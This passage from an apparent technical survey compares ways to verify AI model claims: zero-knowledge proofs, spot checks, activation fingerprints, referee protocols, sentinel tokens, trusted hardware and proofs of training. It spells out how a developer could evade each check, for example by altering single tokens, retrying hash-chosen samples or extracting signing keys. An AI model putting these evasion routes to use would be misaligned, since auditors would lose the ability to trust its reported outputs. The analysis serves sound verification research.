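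Formally, the guarantee allows a provider to skip just under half of the work on every reply. But sampling would nearly always catch a provider skipping that much, because every sampled item has to pass. Small changes are a more serious gap, and Song explicitly excludes them from the guarantee.

This gap is critical for a capability claim, because one token can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a developer changes one token in a 500-token answer, a sample of 105 tokens misses the change with probability (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁵, or about 81%. If the sample includes the changed token, the developer can add new random data to the commitment and try again, since the sample comes from a hash. The system is much better suited to customers worried about a cheaper substitute than to readers worried about an inflated score.

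A live verifier could fix much of this by choosing the samples after the developer has committed to the records for the whole test. The developer would then have only one attempt. To raise a score by 10 percentage points on a 500-question test, it would have to change at least 50 answers, and the chance that the samples miss all 50 changes is 0.81⁵⁰, or about 1 in 40,000. One or two changed answers would still usually go undetected.

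The tolerance also lets a provider skip some of the attention computation. Many earlier tokens have so little influence that leaving them out changes the result by less than ordinary rounding does. Song calculated that a provider who knew exactly which tokens to skip could save 52% to 55% of the computing for Qwen3-4B at 32,768 tokens. Recording one more number per attention head and token reduces the possible saving to between 33% and 37%. Such skipping should hardly change a benchmark score, so it mainly harms customers who pay for the full computation.

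Another method could change the answers more. The provider sets the internal values of earlier tokens to zero partway through the model, then runs the later layers consistently with those zeros. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the computation needed to process a prompt, but hasn't measured how it affects answer quality.

### Proofs with approximate arithmetic

FlashProve-Next accepts approximate results from the model, but the proof still uses exact arithmetic in a finite field. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies proofs in which the prover and verifier also round their numbers. Let C(x) be the exact result of a calculation and y the claimed result. The verifier should always accept an honest prover if y is within a small distance Δ₀ of C(x), and should almost always reject if y is more than a larger distance Δ away.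 Between the two distances, either outcome is allowed.

Sumcheck doesn't achieve this if the verifier just tolerates small errors. In the earlier sumcheck example, the true total was 26 and the honest first message was 11 + 4z. A prover who claims 27 can send 11.5 + 4z, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27. At the random point z = 3 this gives 23.5 instead of 23, so the error has halved. In the second round the prover sends 11.25 + z instead of 11 + z, and the error falls to 0.25. After 30 rounds, an error of 1 would shrink to about a billionth. This trick doesn't help in a finite field, where no nonzero error counts as small, but a verifier who tolerates rounding errors might accept the false total.

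Bitan and colleagues dealt with this problem for sumcheck earlier in 2026 by bounding how far a prover can shrink an error. Das and colleagues extended the method to GKR, which links many sumchecks into a proof of a whole calculation. They draw the random points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can control the errors. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays above the tolerance at every later check. Another version keeps part of the input secret, which a developer would need to do for the weights.

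This is theory so far, and it doesn't fit native models well. Das and colleagues' bound requires a number of digits roughly proportional to the calculation's depth, which is the number of additions and multiplications that must be done one after another. A sum of 5,120 products is at least 14 steps deep, and Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with several such sums in a row, so its depth runs to thousands of steps. The bound therefore requires far more precision than the eight binary digits of bfloat16. The method also handles only additions and multiplications, so functions such as softmax would have to be approximated using those operations.

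### What a missing proof reveals

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, but an outsider can still see when the prover fails to produce one. If the prover sometimes fails because a hidden number was out of range, each failure reveals something about that number. For example, a rival who suspects that a secret model is a lightly modified copy of a downloadable one could search for a prompt on which the downloadable model exceeds an error limit, send it to the secret model and see whether a proof comes back.

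Even rare failures break strict zero knowledge. If an honest provider fails on one reply in 2²⁰ (about a million), someone who sends that many requests has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. A provider that served the native model but proved the integer one would fail far more often, because it could not prove any reply on which the two models disagree.

Song sets the error limits so that an honest run can never exceed them. This works only if the chips and kernels meet the contract, and PyTorch's default settings did not. Announcing an outage after a numerical failure would reveal the same information, so Song allows outages only for reasons unrelated to the hidden numbers, such as a crashed machine.

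Integer models can have the same problem. Sable's arithmetic is undefined when certain intermediate values leave their permitted range. Solberg checked 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 artificial sequences designed to cause trouble, and none of them triggered this. The developer of a secret model knows its weights, though, and could search for an input that does. The developer could also blame a refusal on a technical fault whenever the model got a question wrong, because customers can't run the model to check, as they could if the weights were public.

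A capability claim needs a rule for missing proofs. If the developer wants to show a high score, the scoring program can count every unproved answer as wrong. If the developer publishes only a proof of the total, outsiders don't learn which answers were counted as wrong. If the developer claims that a model scores below some limit, as in a test of dangerous skills, the program has to count unproved answers as correct.

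## Choosing a cheaper check

If a developer proves every answer in zero knowledge, the verifier needs only a commitment to the weights and an ordinary computer. Every check that takes less computation requires more of the verifier, who may have to hold the weights, trust someone else, or accept that some careful cheating could go undetected.

### Proving a sample of the answers

A developer can keep using zero-knowledge proofs but make fewer of them. In a spot check of a benchmark, the developer commits to all the answers and proves that the scoring rule gives them the stated total. The verifier then picks some answers at random, and the developer proves that the committed model produced them. For the 14,042-question exam discussed earlier, proving 300 answers instead of all of them would cut the proving time on one H100 from 36 hours to about 46 minutes, the size of the proofs from 264 GB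 to 5.6 GB, and the time to check them one at a time from 66 hours to 85 minutes.

Call an answer false if the committed model did not give it. If a fraction p of the answers is false, a random sample of k answers contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of the answers are false, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. Cankaya points out that the total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a test of a million questions would also need only 300 proofs. Sampling saves much less work on short tests. If a 500-question test has five false answers, a 95% chance of catching one takes about 225 proofs, nearly half the test.

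This uncertainty matters little for a claim about an average, because a cheat has to falsify many answers to move the average. Raising the exam score by three percentage points requires falsifying at least 3% of the answers, and the sample would miss all of them only about once in 9,000 attempts. The sample would miss a cheat who raised the score by a tenth of a point about 74% of the time, since that takes only 14 false answers. But a gain that small hardly matters, because the exam's margin of error is about 0.7 points at a score of 80%.

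A spot check is not enough for a claim about one reply. The sample has only a 2% chance of including any particular answer, so a customer who cares about one reply needs a proof of that reply. A spot check is also not enough for a claim that something never happened. If a developer says that a model refused all 14,042 dangerous requests in a test, one falsified answer would make the claim untrue, and the spot check would miss that answer 98% of the time.

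A live verifier or a public lottery has to choose the sample after the commitment. If a hash chose it, the developer could retry in private until the sample contained no false answers. With 1% false answers, raising the number of tries needed to 2¹⁰⁰ would require proofs for roughly 5,500 answers, or 39% of the exam. A missing proof must also void the whole score, because otherwise the developer could blame a technical fault whenever the sample included a false answer.

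Song's sampling can miss a small change within a reply. A spot check avoids this problem because it proves every step of the answers it selects.

### Opening random paths

Another way to save work is to replace the zero-knowledge proof with a few openings from a Merkle tree. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, treat a model as layers of neurons. Each neuron's value, called its activation, is

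aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where the aᵢ are activations in the previous layer, the wᵢⱼ are weights, and φ is a fixed function. If a neuron has inputs 3 and 4 with weights 2 and −1, and φ turns negative numbers into zero, its activation must be 2. The developer commits to the weights once and to all the activations for each answer. The check then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer.
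2. The developer opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recomputes the activation and compares.
4. The verifier picks one of the neuron's inputs at random and repeats the check there, until it reaches the model's input, which it already knows.

Checking isolated neurons would work badly because, in the experiments, different models had similar activations in the early layers and diverged mostly in the later ones. A check in an early layer would often pass even for a different model. A path crosses every layer and ends at an input that the developer cannot change.

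The protocol assumes trace separation, which means that if two models give substantially different outputs for the same input, their activations must also differ substantially. The activations of a cheaper model should then fail the check against the committed weights. No one has proved this assumption for language models, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weight matrices differ by about 5% on average. The average gap in activations grew from about 0.01 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.27 in the last. They also searched for forged activations with an optimization method, and the gap never fell below 0.37 in about 3.5 million path tests.

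These gaps are indirect evidence, however, because they measure the distance from the committed model's true activations, which the verifier never sees. The verifier tests only whether neighbouring layers are consistent, and forged activations could be far from the true ones and still be consistent almost everywhere.

The protocol is fast. The researchers compared it with zkLLM for Llama-2-7B on a consumer graphics card, taking zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

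| | Random paths | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's time | 5.8 ms to commit | 388 s to prove |
| Verifier's time | 12 ms | 2.4 s |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

Newer proof systems are much faster than zkLLM, but even one 60 times as fast would take more than six seconds, about a thousand times as long as the commitment takes.

The protocol is weak at detecting small, targeted changes. If a cheat alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path finds it with probability 1/4,096. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 12,300 paths, which would require the developer to open about 95% of that layer's weights. Anchuri and colleagues, who released the protocol in March 2026, leave security against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem. They designed the protocol mainly to detect a provider that runs a different model, such as a cheaper one, and a developer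 who runs the right model but tampers with some of its answers is harder to catch.

The openings are a problem for a secret model because they contain real weights. The researchers suggest, but have not yet built, a zero-knowledge proof that the values on the chosen path satisfy the equations. This should take much less work than proving the whole forward pass.

### Running the model again

A verifier who has the weights can check an answer by running the model. This takes less time than producing the answer did, because one forward pass can process the whole finished text. But rounding errors make results differ slightly even when the prover is honest, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow.

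*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares fingerprints of the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last internal layer, because rounding mostly disturbs small ones, and encodes them and their positions as a 258-byte polynomial. The verifier reruns the model on the text and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their power of two. The check fails if more than 38 do, or if the finer digits differ too much.

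Honest runs on different chips and software never produced more than 28 mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model produced at least 125. The method had more trouble separating 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and slight further training of the model would also be hard to detect. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a project that trained a model partly on strangers' computers. Auditors could check a batch of text up to 100 times faster than the provider generated it. Providers didn't know which batches the auditors would check and earned rewards only for valid batches.

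Fingerprints have a serious gap when used for a benchmark. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fingerprint shows that the model processed the text but not that it generated the text. A developer could have a person or a stronger model write the answers, then run the claimed model over them and save its fingerprints, which would match perfectly.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the provider's choice of tokens. Many programs draw a random token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed that generated the noise, it can add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. When the choices differ, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token is below the total for its own. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.2 for "cat" and 5.1 for "dog". Rounding could explain why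 the provider chose "dog", but a token with a total of 2 would be suspicious.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the shortfalls over 300 tokens distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses internal values into small fingerprints and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. Neither method can show who chose the words.

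Token-DiFR tests a batch of thousands of tokens as a whole rather than testing each reply. This works well against a provider that always serves a cheaper model. But if a developer changed only a few multiple-choice answers, and only where the correct letter was the model's close second choice, the changes would probably fall within the normal noise.

Exact re-execution, which Cankaya proposes for agreements between rival nations, removes this tolerance, but the verifier needs the exact weights. It can also be done on a sample. Cankaya considers checking 3,200 texts a day, each 6,000 tokens long, for a model with 100 billion active weights. The raw arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy, and emulating the rounding of Nvidia chips would probably multiply that by at least ten. If one record in 1,000 is false, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one false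 record.

A verifier with too little computing power to run the model can still check it if the weights are public. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a system unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, a server does the large matrix multiplications, while the customer's computer does the rest and checks the server's results. Before any questions arrive, someone encodes the weight matrices with an error-correcting code. The code spreads an error in a single entry over many places, so the customer can find it by testing a few random ones. A laptop with no separate graphics card received and checked 7 to 15 tokens a second from the 400-billion-weight version of Llama 4, with almost no extra work for the server. FlashProve takes about 59 seconds to prove one token of the same model. A customer of an open model therefore has little need for a zero-knowledge proof.

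### Making two providers disagree

A verifier can also give the same job to several providers and investigate only if their results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle such disputes. Each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the run, and a referee compares the lists to find the first operation where they differ. If the providers agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee recomputes that operation to see which of them is wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

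The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but it accepts a false one if all of them cheat together. Honest providers must also get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that does the additions in the same order on every chip. The software roughly doubled the running time of a model with 8 billion weights, so two providers together do about four times the computing of one ordinary run, which is still far less than a zero-knowledge proof takes. But it handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics processor, while large commercial models usually run at lower precision on several processors.

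This arrangement makes sense for an open model that many companies offer. For a closed model, the developer would have to give its weights to a second provider that had no reason to help it cheat. The developer could satisfy the protocol with two of its own data centres, but that wouldn't convince anyone because it would control both.

### Hiding test tokens in an encrypted prompt

Some systems let a provider run a model on an encrypted prompt without being able to read it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to check the provider. The user mixes a few sentinel tokens into the prompt at random positions and arranges the attention so that these tokens and the real prompt do not affect each other. The user has a stored list of the scores the correct model gives for the sentinels. The provider cannot tell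 which tokens are sentinels, so if it ran a different model on the prompt, the sentinels' scores would be wrong too.

Three sentinels were enough to tell models apart. Repeated honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the distance measure that Pal and colleagues used, while a single extra training step changed the scores by at least 471. The method also suits benchmarks because a developer who cannot read the questions cannot pick out the ones that need a better answer.

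A provider can still skip a few tokens at random. If it leaves out one token from a prompt of 100 tokens and three sentinels, it has a 97% chance of passing. This saves hardly any computing but could damage the answer.

Checks built on private inference also have a smaller speed advantage than they first appear to. Pal and colleagues designed a second protocol, called logit fingerprinting with noise, and ran it with a form of secure multiparty computation. They report that it was about 15 times as fast for one forward pass of Llama-2-7B as zkLLM, which they treat as the state of the art in zero-knowledge systems. But zkLLM takes at least 40 times as long as Sable for the same work, so newer proof systems have probably removed most or all of that advantage.

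The sentinel method assumes public weights and a trusted party that computes the stored scores. Pal and colleagues suggest that this party could prove the scores in zero knowledge, which it would have to do only once. A developer that keeps its weights secret might be able to use the same idea, but nobody has worked out how.

### Who can hold the weights

Most of these checks are of little use between rivals because they require someone other than the developer to have the weights. A company that shares its weights with a competitor gives away the model, but if it shares only a hash of them, the competitor can't run the model to test it.

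A third party could hold the weights instead. It would confirm that they match the published commitment, rerun a sample of the test and announce the result. The developer would have to trust this party not to leak the weights, and everyone else would have to trust it not to lie, because the rerun leaves no proof they could check. Two companies in the same country might agree on an auditing firm or a government institute, but two rival states may not find anyone they both trust with such a valuable file.

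### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can keep the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected machine, so no outsider has to hold them. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains how the company's chips do this. During manufacture, NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each graphics processor, where software cannot read it. When the machine starts, the graphics processor signs a report on its own state, and the main processor supplies measurements of the protected software. In a step called attestation, a service run by NVIDIA compares the report and measurements with approved values. The developer sends the key that decrypts the weights only after this check.

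For a capability claim, the approved program would hash the weights, compare the result with the commitment, run the test and sign the score. The program has to sign the score itself because attestation normally happens only at start-up. The verifier also has to know that the program does what it should, which is difficult if parts of the code are secret.

Trusted hardware slows the model only slightly. NVIDIA tested a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, 17 billion of them active, and found that protection reduced tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%. These are the vendor's own figures, but even a large error would leave the slowdown far below FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times on a model of similar size. Trusted hardware can also run the native model on long agent tasks, which no current proof system can do.

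In return, the verifier has to trust the chip. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine defeat its trusted hardware's protection. Merbaum and colleagues also warn that the guarantees may not always hold in practice. Physical access is a particular concern for capability claims because the party making the claim often owns the machine or rents it from a close partner. A developer that extracted a valid signing key could sign any score it liked, and the false statement would look the same as a true one. Putting the machine in a building the developer doesn't control would help, but someone else might then extract the developer's weights.

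A rival state also has reason to doubt the chip's manufacturer, which puts the signing key into the chip and runs the service that approves the report. A Chinese ministry checking an American company's claim would have to trust that another American company had kept no copy of the key and would not approve a false report under pressure from its government. An American agency would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Song adds that this kind of attestation works only on certain graphics processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Even if it did work on those chips, a developer that designs its own chips would be vouching for its own claims.

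### The checks side by side

| Check | What the verifier must hold | Whom or what it must trust | What a cheat could still get away with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every answer | A commitment | The proof system | Almost nothing, if the proof system is sound |
| Spot check of 300 answers | A commitment | The proof system and the random choice | A few false answers; 1% escapes about 5% of the time |
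| Random paths | A commitment, but the openings reveal weights | The assumption that different models have different activations | Small changes to a few neurons |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The weights | Its own copy of the model | Answers that someone else wrote |
| Token-DiFR | The weights and the random seed | Its own copy of the model | Rare changes between nearly tied tokens |
| Exact re-execution | The weights and a record of the hardware, software and batch sizes | Its own copy of the model | False records too rare for the sample to include |
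| Verde | The model's structure and the data for one disputed operation | At least one provider | Anything, if all the providers cheat together |
| Sentinel tokens | A list of correct scores | Whoever made the list, and the encryption | Skipping a few tokens |
| Trusted hardware | The approved values and the chip maker's public key | The chip maker and whoever has access to the machine | Anything, with an extracted signing key |

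Full proofs, spot checks and trusted hardware are currently the only checks that let a developer avoid giving its secret weights to someone else. The developer can also combine them, for example by running the whole exam in trusted hardware and then proving 300 randomly chosen answers in zero knowledge. It would then have to forge the hardware's signature to falsify even one answer, and would probably still fail the spot check if it falsified many. The hardware would have to run the integer model, because the native model would give some answers that the developer could not prove.

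## Proving facts about training

A proof of a score shows that a developer has weights that achieve it, but not where the weights came from. The developer might have trained them on the test questions, copied them from an open model or stolen them from a competitor. A verifier needs evidence about the training to rule these out.

The training data bears most directly on a capability claim, because none of the checks described so far can show that the developer kept a public test out of the training data. The amount of computing matters when a company claims a better method, such as one that matched a rival's score with a tenth of the computing. Whether the company itself trained the model matters when judging if it could build a stronger one next year.

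Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples and measures the loss. A backward pass then works out the gradient, which says how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. In the simplest method, the update is

new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. With η = 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48. Anyone who has the starting weights, the data, its order and the settings can repeat the run, apart from rounding differences. But repeating all of it takes as much computing as the original training, so most methods check only a part.

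### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep a log from which a verifier can re-run selected stretches of training.

1. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. Nobody else can then present the log as their own.
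3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the stated distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own log.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the Q pairs of neighbouring checkpoints between which the weights changed most.
5. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair, repeats the k steps with the logged batches, and measures the distance between its own weights and the next logged checkpoint. The log passes if every distance is at most a threshold δ.

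The threshold is necessary because different chips round differently, so repeating even an honest run doesn't give exactly the same result. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it near the average size of a few ordinary updates. They check the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small, so a jump between checkpoints that didn't come from training should stand out.

If a pass through the data takes 10,000 steps, with k = 100 and Q = 5, the verifier repeats 500 steps, or 5% of the work. It needs only the examples used in those steps, but over ten passes that would come to about 40% of the data set. Storage is a bigger burden. One checkpoint of a model with 400 billion 16-bit weights takes up 800 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints need 800 terabytes.

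Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. Later research showed that this guarantee does not hold as claimed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several studies in which forged logs passed the check. Such a log is therefore weak evidence on its own, though later methods reuse its main idea of saving checkpoints and re-running some of the steps between them.

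### Proofs of training data

Proof-of-learning was meant to stop forgers who use less computation than the original training run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) aimed for a check that also works against a developer willing to use more. Their verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, and tests whether that data produced the model.

Part of the defence is to take the random choices away from the developer. The developer hashes every example, then hashes all the results together with one random number r:

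s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

The value s, called the seed, determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later changes one character in one example, the seed changes, and the new order is unrelated to the old one. A developer therefore can't finish a run and then look for a more respectable data set that would have led to the same weights.

The verifier must also confirm that the developer really trained on the listed examples. For this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly fits an example unusually well just after training on it. They define the memorization of an example d by weights W as

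M(d, W) = (average loss on examples kept out of training) − (loss on d).

Suppose the average loss on held-out examples is 3.2. If the loss on a batch is 3.2 before the model trains on it and 3.1 just after, the batch's memorization rises from 0 to 0.1, then fades as training continues. If a developer lists examples it never used, this rise doesn't appear at the expected checkpoint.

This test needs only forward passes, and a sample of 1% of the examples is enough. Choi and colleagues estimate the extra computation at 1.3% of that used in the original training, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. They tested the method on GPT-2 and on public checkpoints of other models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models and weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

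The test can reveal that a developer skipped some of the listed data, but not that it added extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to look for. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one stretch of training. The weights moved further than usual during that stretch, and re-running it confirmed that something was wrong. But the researchers acknowledge that a modest addition confined to a few stretches would escape detection.

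This is a serious limitation for contamination. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, adding 100 copies of a 5,000-problem test to the training data inflated scores. At 200 tokens per problem, those copies total 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of a data set of 10 trillion tokens.

The method also assumes that the developer trusts the verifier with its data, weights and code, and that the verifier has hardware that can re-run parts of the training. Choi and colleagues offer no proof of security and describe their tests as heuristics. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, because the developer can't hash those answers before the model has produced them.

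### Training the model twice

An auditor could repeat the whole run and compare the final weights. Before Srivastava and colleagues' work, this didn't work across different types of chip, because rounding differences build up over thousands of steps until the two models clearly differ. Any threshold for the allowed distance between the two sets of weights would have to be large enough to cover this drift.

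Their solution is to calculate with more digits than the final model needs, round after each operation, and log the rounding direction when a result is close to the point where rounding switches from down to up. Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to whole numbers. The trainer's chip gives 2.4999, which rounds to 2, and the auditor's gives 2.5001, which would round to 3. The trainer logs "down", so the auditor also rounds to 2.

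The auditor mustn't follow a rounding instruction for every value. If the trainer had 2.0001 and the auditor 1.9999, both would round to 2 without an instruction, but an instruction to round down would make the auditor round to 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its value is far enough from the rounded result.

With this log, the auditor gets exactly the same weights as an honest trainer. Each party builds a Merkle tree from hashes of its checkpoints. If the roots differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint at which they disagree, and a judge reruns only the short stretch of training before it, much as the referee does in Verde.

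Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and further trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. The final weights matched exactly across three types of Nvidia graphics processor. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor used only about 20 of the logged directions in each step.

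A client who relies on this scheme has to assume that at least one auditor is honest. The auditor receives the training data and ends up with the weights, so a developer with a secret model can use only auditors it trusts. The auditor also has to pay for a complete training run. If a run costs $100 million, the audit would cost at least $130 million at the measured slowdowns. The real figure would probably be higher, since large models train mostly in 16-bit arithmetic and chips are much slower at the higher precision this method needs.

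### Logging every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that avoids the second run. After every update, the system records a fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the batch. It makes the fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much thinner matrix and hashing the result. Changing only a few weights would alter the fingerprint, so anyone who wants to cheat without altering it has to change many weights at once. The system also replays random steps to check that the logged data produced the logged change.

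Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest run, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The finished record lets a verifier check for contamination by asking whether the developer used a given piece of text.

The reliability of the answer depends on how many steps the system replays. If the 100 million contaminated tokens in the earlier example filled 25 steps of 4 million tokens each, replaying 1% of all steps would have only a 22% chance of including at least one of them. To reach 95%, the system would have to replay about 11% of the run.

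The practical version also relies on software that runs on the developer's machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma scrambled this program to make it hard to analyse, and assume the developer can't imitate or alter it. A client of a small company might accept that assumption, but a rival state would expect a well-funded laboratory to try to imitate or alter the program. The system's guarantees also hold only when the verifier has at least the final weights, so it doesn't yet suit closed models.

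### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer could in principle keep everything secret by committing to the data, the starting weights and the final weights, then proving that the stated training procedure produces the final weights from the other two. The proof has to cover a forward pass, a backward pass and an update for every step. Liang and colleagues avoid this work by proving how well the finished model performs, so their proof doesn't show how the developer trained it.

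The weights add to the proving time because they change at every training step. FlashProve's 39-minute commitment to Llama 4 Maverick is acceptable because the developer makes it only once. In a proof of training, renewing the same kind of commitment after each of a million steps would by itself take 74 years on one graphics processor.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proves the full training of a much smaller network. The network was a 10-million-weight version of the image classifier VGG-11, trained with 16 images per batch. Each new proof also confirms the one before it, so the last proof covers the entire run. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps the run had.

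Kaizen's proofs are slow to make. An early version of the paper gives 22 minutes per training step, and Liang and colleagues give about 15. At 15 minutes, one pass through a standard set of 50,000 small images would take 33 days to prove. Srivastava and colleagues needed 6 seconds per step to train and audit a network of the same type, though their auditor sees everything. Some later work is much faster than Kaizen. Liu and Sharma quote less than a second per update for another system on a model with 10 million weights.

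For large language models, researchers have produced proofs only for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, now called VeriLoRA, for an efficient form of fine-tuning known as LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so one commitment to them lasts for the whole run. It learns a small correction to each weight matrix, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix with 26 million weights, the two thin matrices typically have about 82,000 weights in total.

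VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one training step of a 13-billion-weight model. A long training run can have a million steps, which would take about eight years to prove at that rate.

| System | What one step covers | Proving time per step | Time for a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | All 10 million weights, 16 images | About 15 minutes | 29 years |
| VeriLoRA | Small corrections to a 13-billion-weight model, one text | About 250 seconds | 8 years |
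| VFT | Small corrections, 2,048 tokens; model size not stated | 17 to 31 seconds on 2 to 4 graphics processors | 6 to 12 months |

The figures for VFT, a newer fine-tuning system, come from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

Eight years is far too low an estimate for the full training of a 13-billion-weight model. Committing to intermediate values takes VeriLoRA up to another 554 seconds per step, which would bring the total to about 25 years. Each step also used a single text, while a real batch can contain thousands, and the proof covered only updates to the small corrections. A developer could spread the proving over many machines, though, so total computing is a better measure than years. Xia and colleagues put VeriLoRA's overhead at about 1,000 times the ordinary step. At that ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion.

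Some of the proving time per token should fall as batches grow. When Xia and colleagues increased the text in a fine-tuning step from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the time spent opening the commitments to the fixed weights hardly changed. Memory is a harder limit. A step for a 13-billion-weight model did not fit in a graphics processor's 40 gigabytes of memory and had to run on one with 80.

If proofs of training became affordable, auditors could use them to learn about secret data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data. An auditor can later request the result of almost any calculation on the weights and data. For example, the auditor could ask how many questions from a test appear in the data and get the number with a proof. The auditor would have to design the calculation well, since a search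 for exact matches would miss reworded questions.

### A blueprint for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a developer doesn't need to prove every step of training. Its five-part blueprint, written with agreements between states in mind, combines commitments during training with random checks.

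1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the data set, the starting weights and any promised limits, such as a maximum number of operations.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves in a zkVM that the step followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the developer hashes six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step and adds the results to a public chain of hashes.
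4. A device that belongs to the auditor records and hashes the traffic between the machines. Without this independent record, the developer could commit to a run that never took place.
5. The auditor picks random steps and random entries in their tables. The developer repeats the relevant calculations and proves in the zkVM that each entry matches the earlier hash and follows from its inputs. Where the values also travelled between machines, they must match the recorded traffic too.

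The zkVM would have special instructions for the floating-point formats used in training. The proof would therefore cover the chips' actual arithmetic, including its rounding, without needing an integer model. The auditor would see only a hash of the training procedure, so the architecture could stay secret too, apart from the number of layers and the rough size.

The random checks work well for finding widespread deviations. If 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses all of them with probability about 10⁻²⁰. But a large matrix product can have over 30 million entries, and the sample would almost always miss a single wrong one.

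Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion weights, on a training budget of $100 million. Training would become 2% to 10% more expensive. Most of the increase comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, and hashing adds 0.5% to 1.5%. The proofs would add about $326,000 for 10,000 checks of single operations, several hundred larger checks and ten complete steps.

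These figures differ greatly from a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues, which put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times. The two estimates describe different tasks, though, and the blueprint is affordable because it leaves nearly everything unproved. By its own figures, proving every entry of one step would cost about $3 billion, while an average step in a $100 million run of 100,000 steps costs $1,000. That is an overhead of three million times, even though the calculation assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens.

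Whether that is good enough depends on the claim, but it suits claims about total computation well. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and relies on developers to report the number. Under the blueprint, each proof would carry a running total and show that it is below the promised limit. The auditor could also count the steps from the network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

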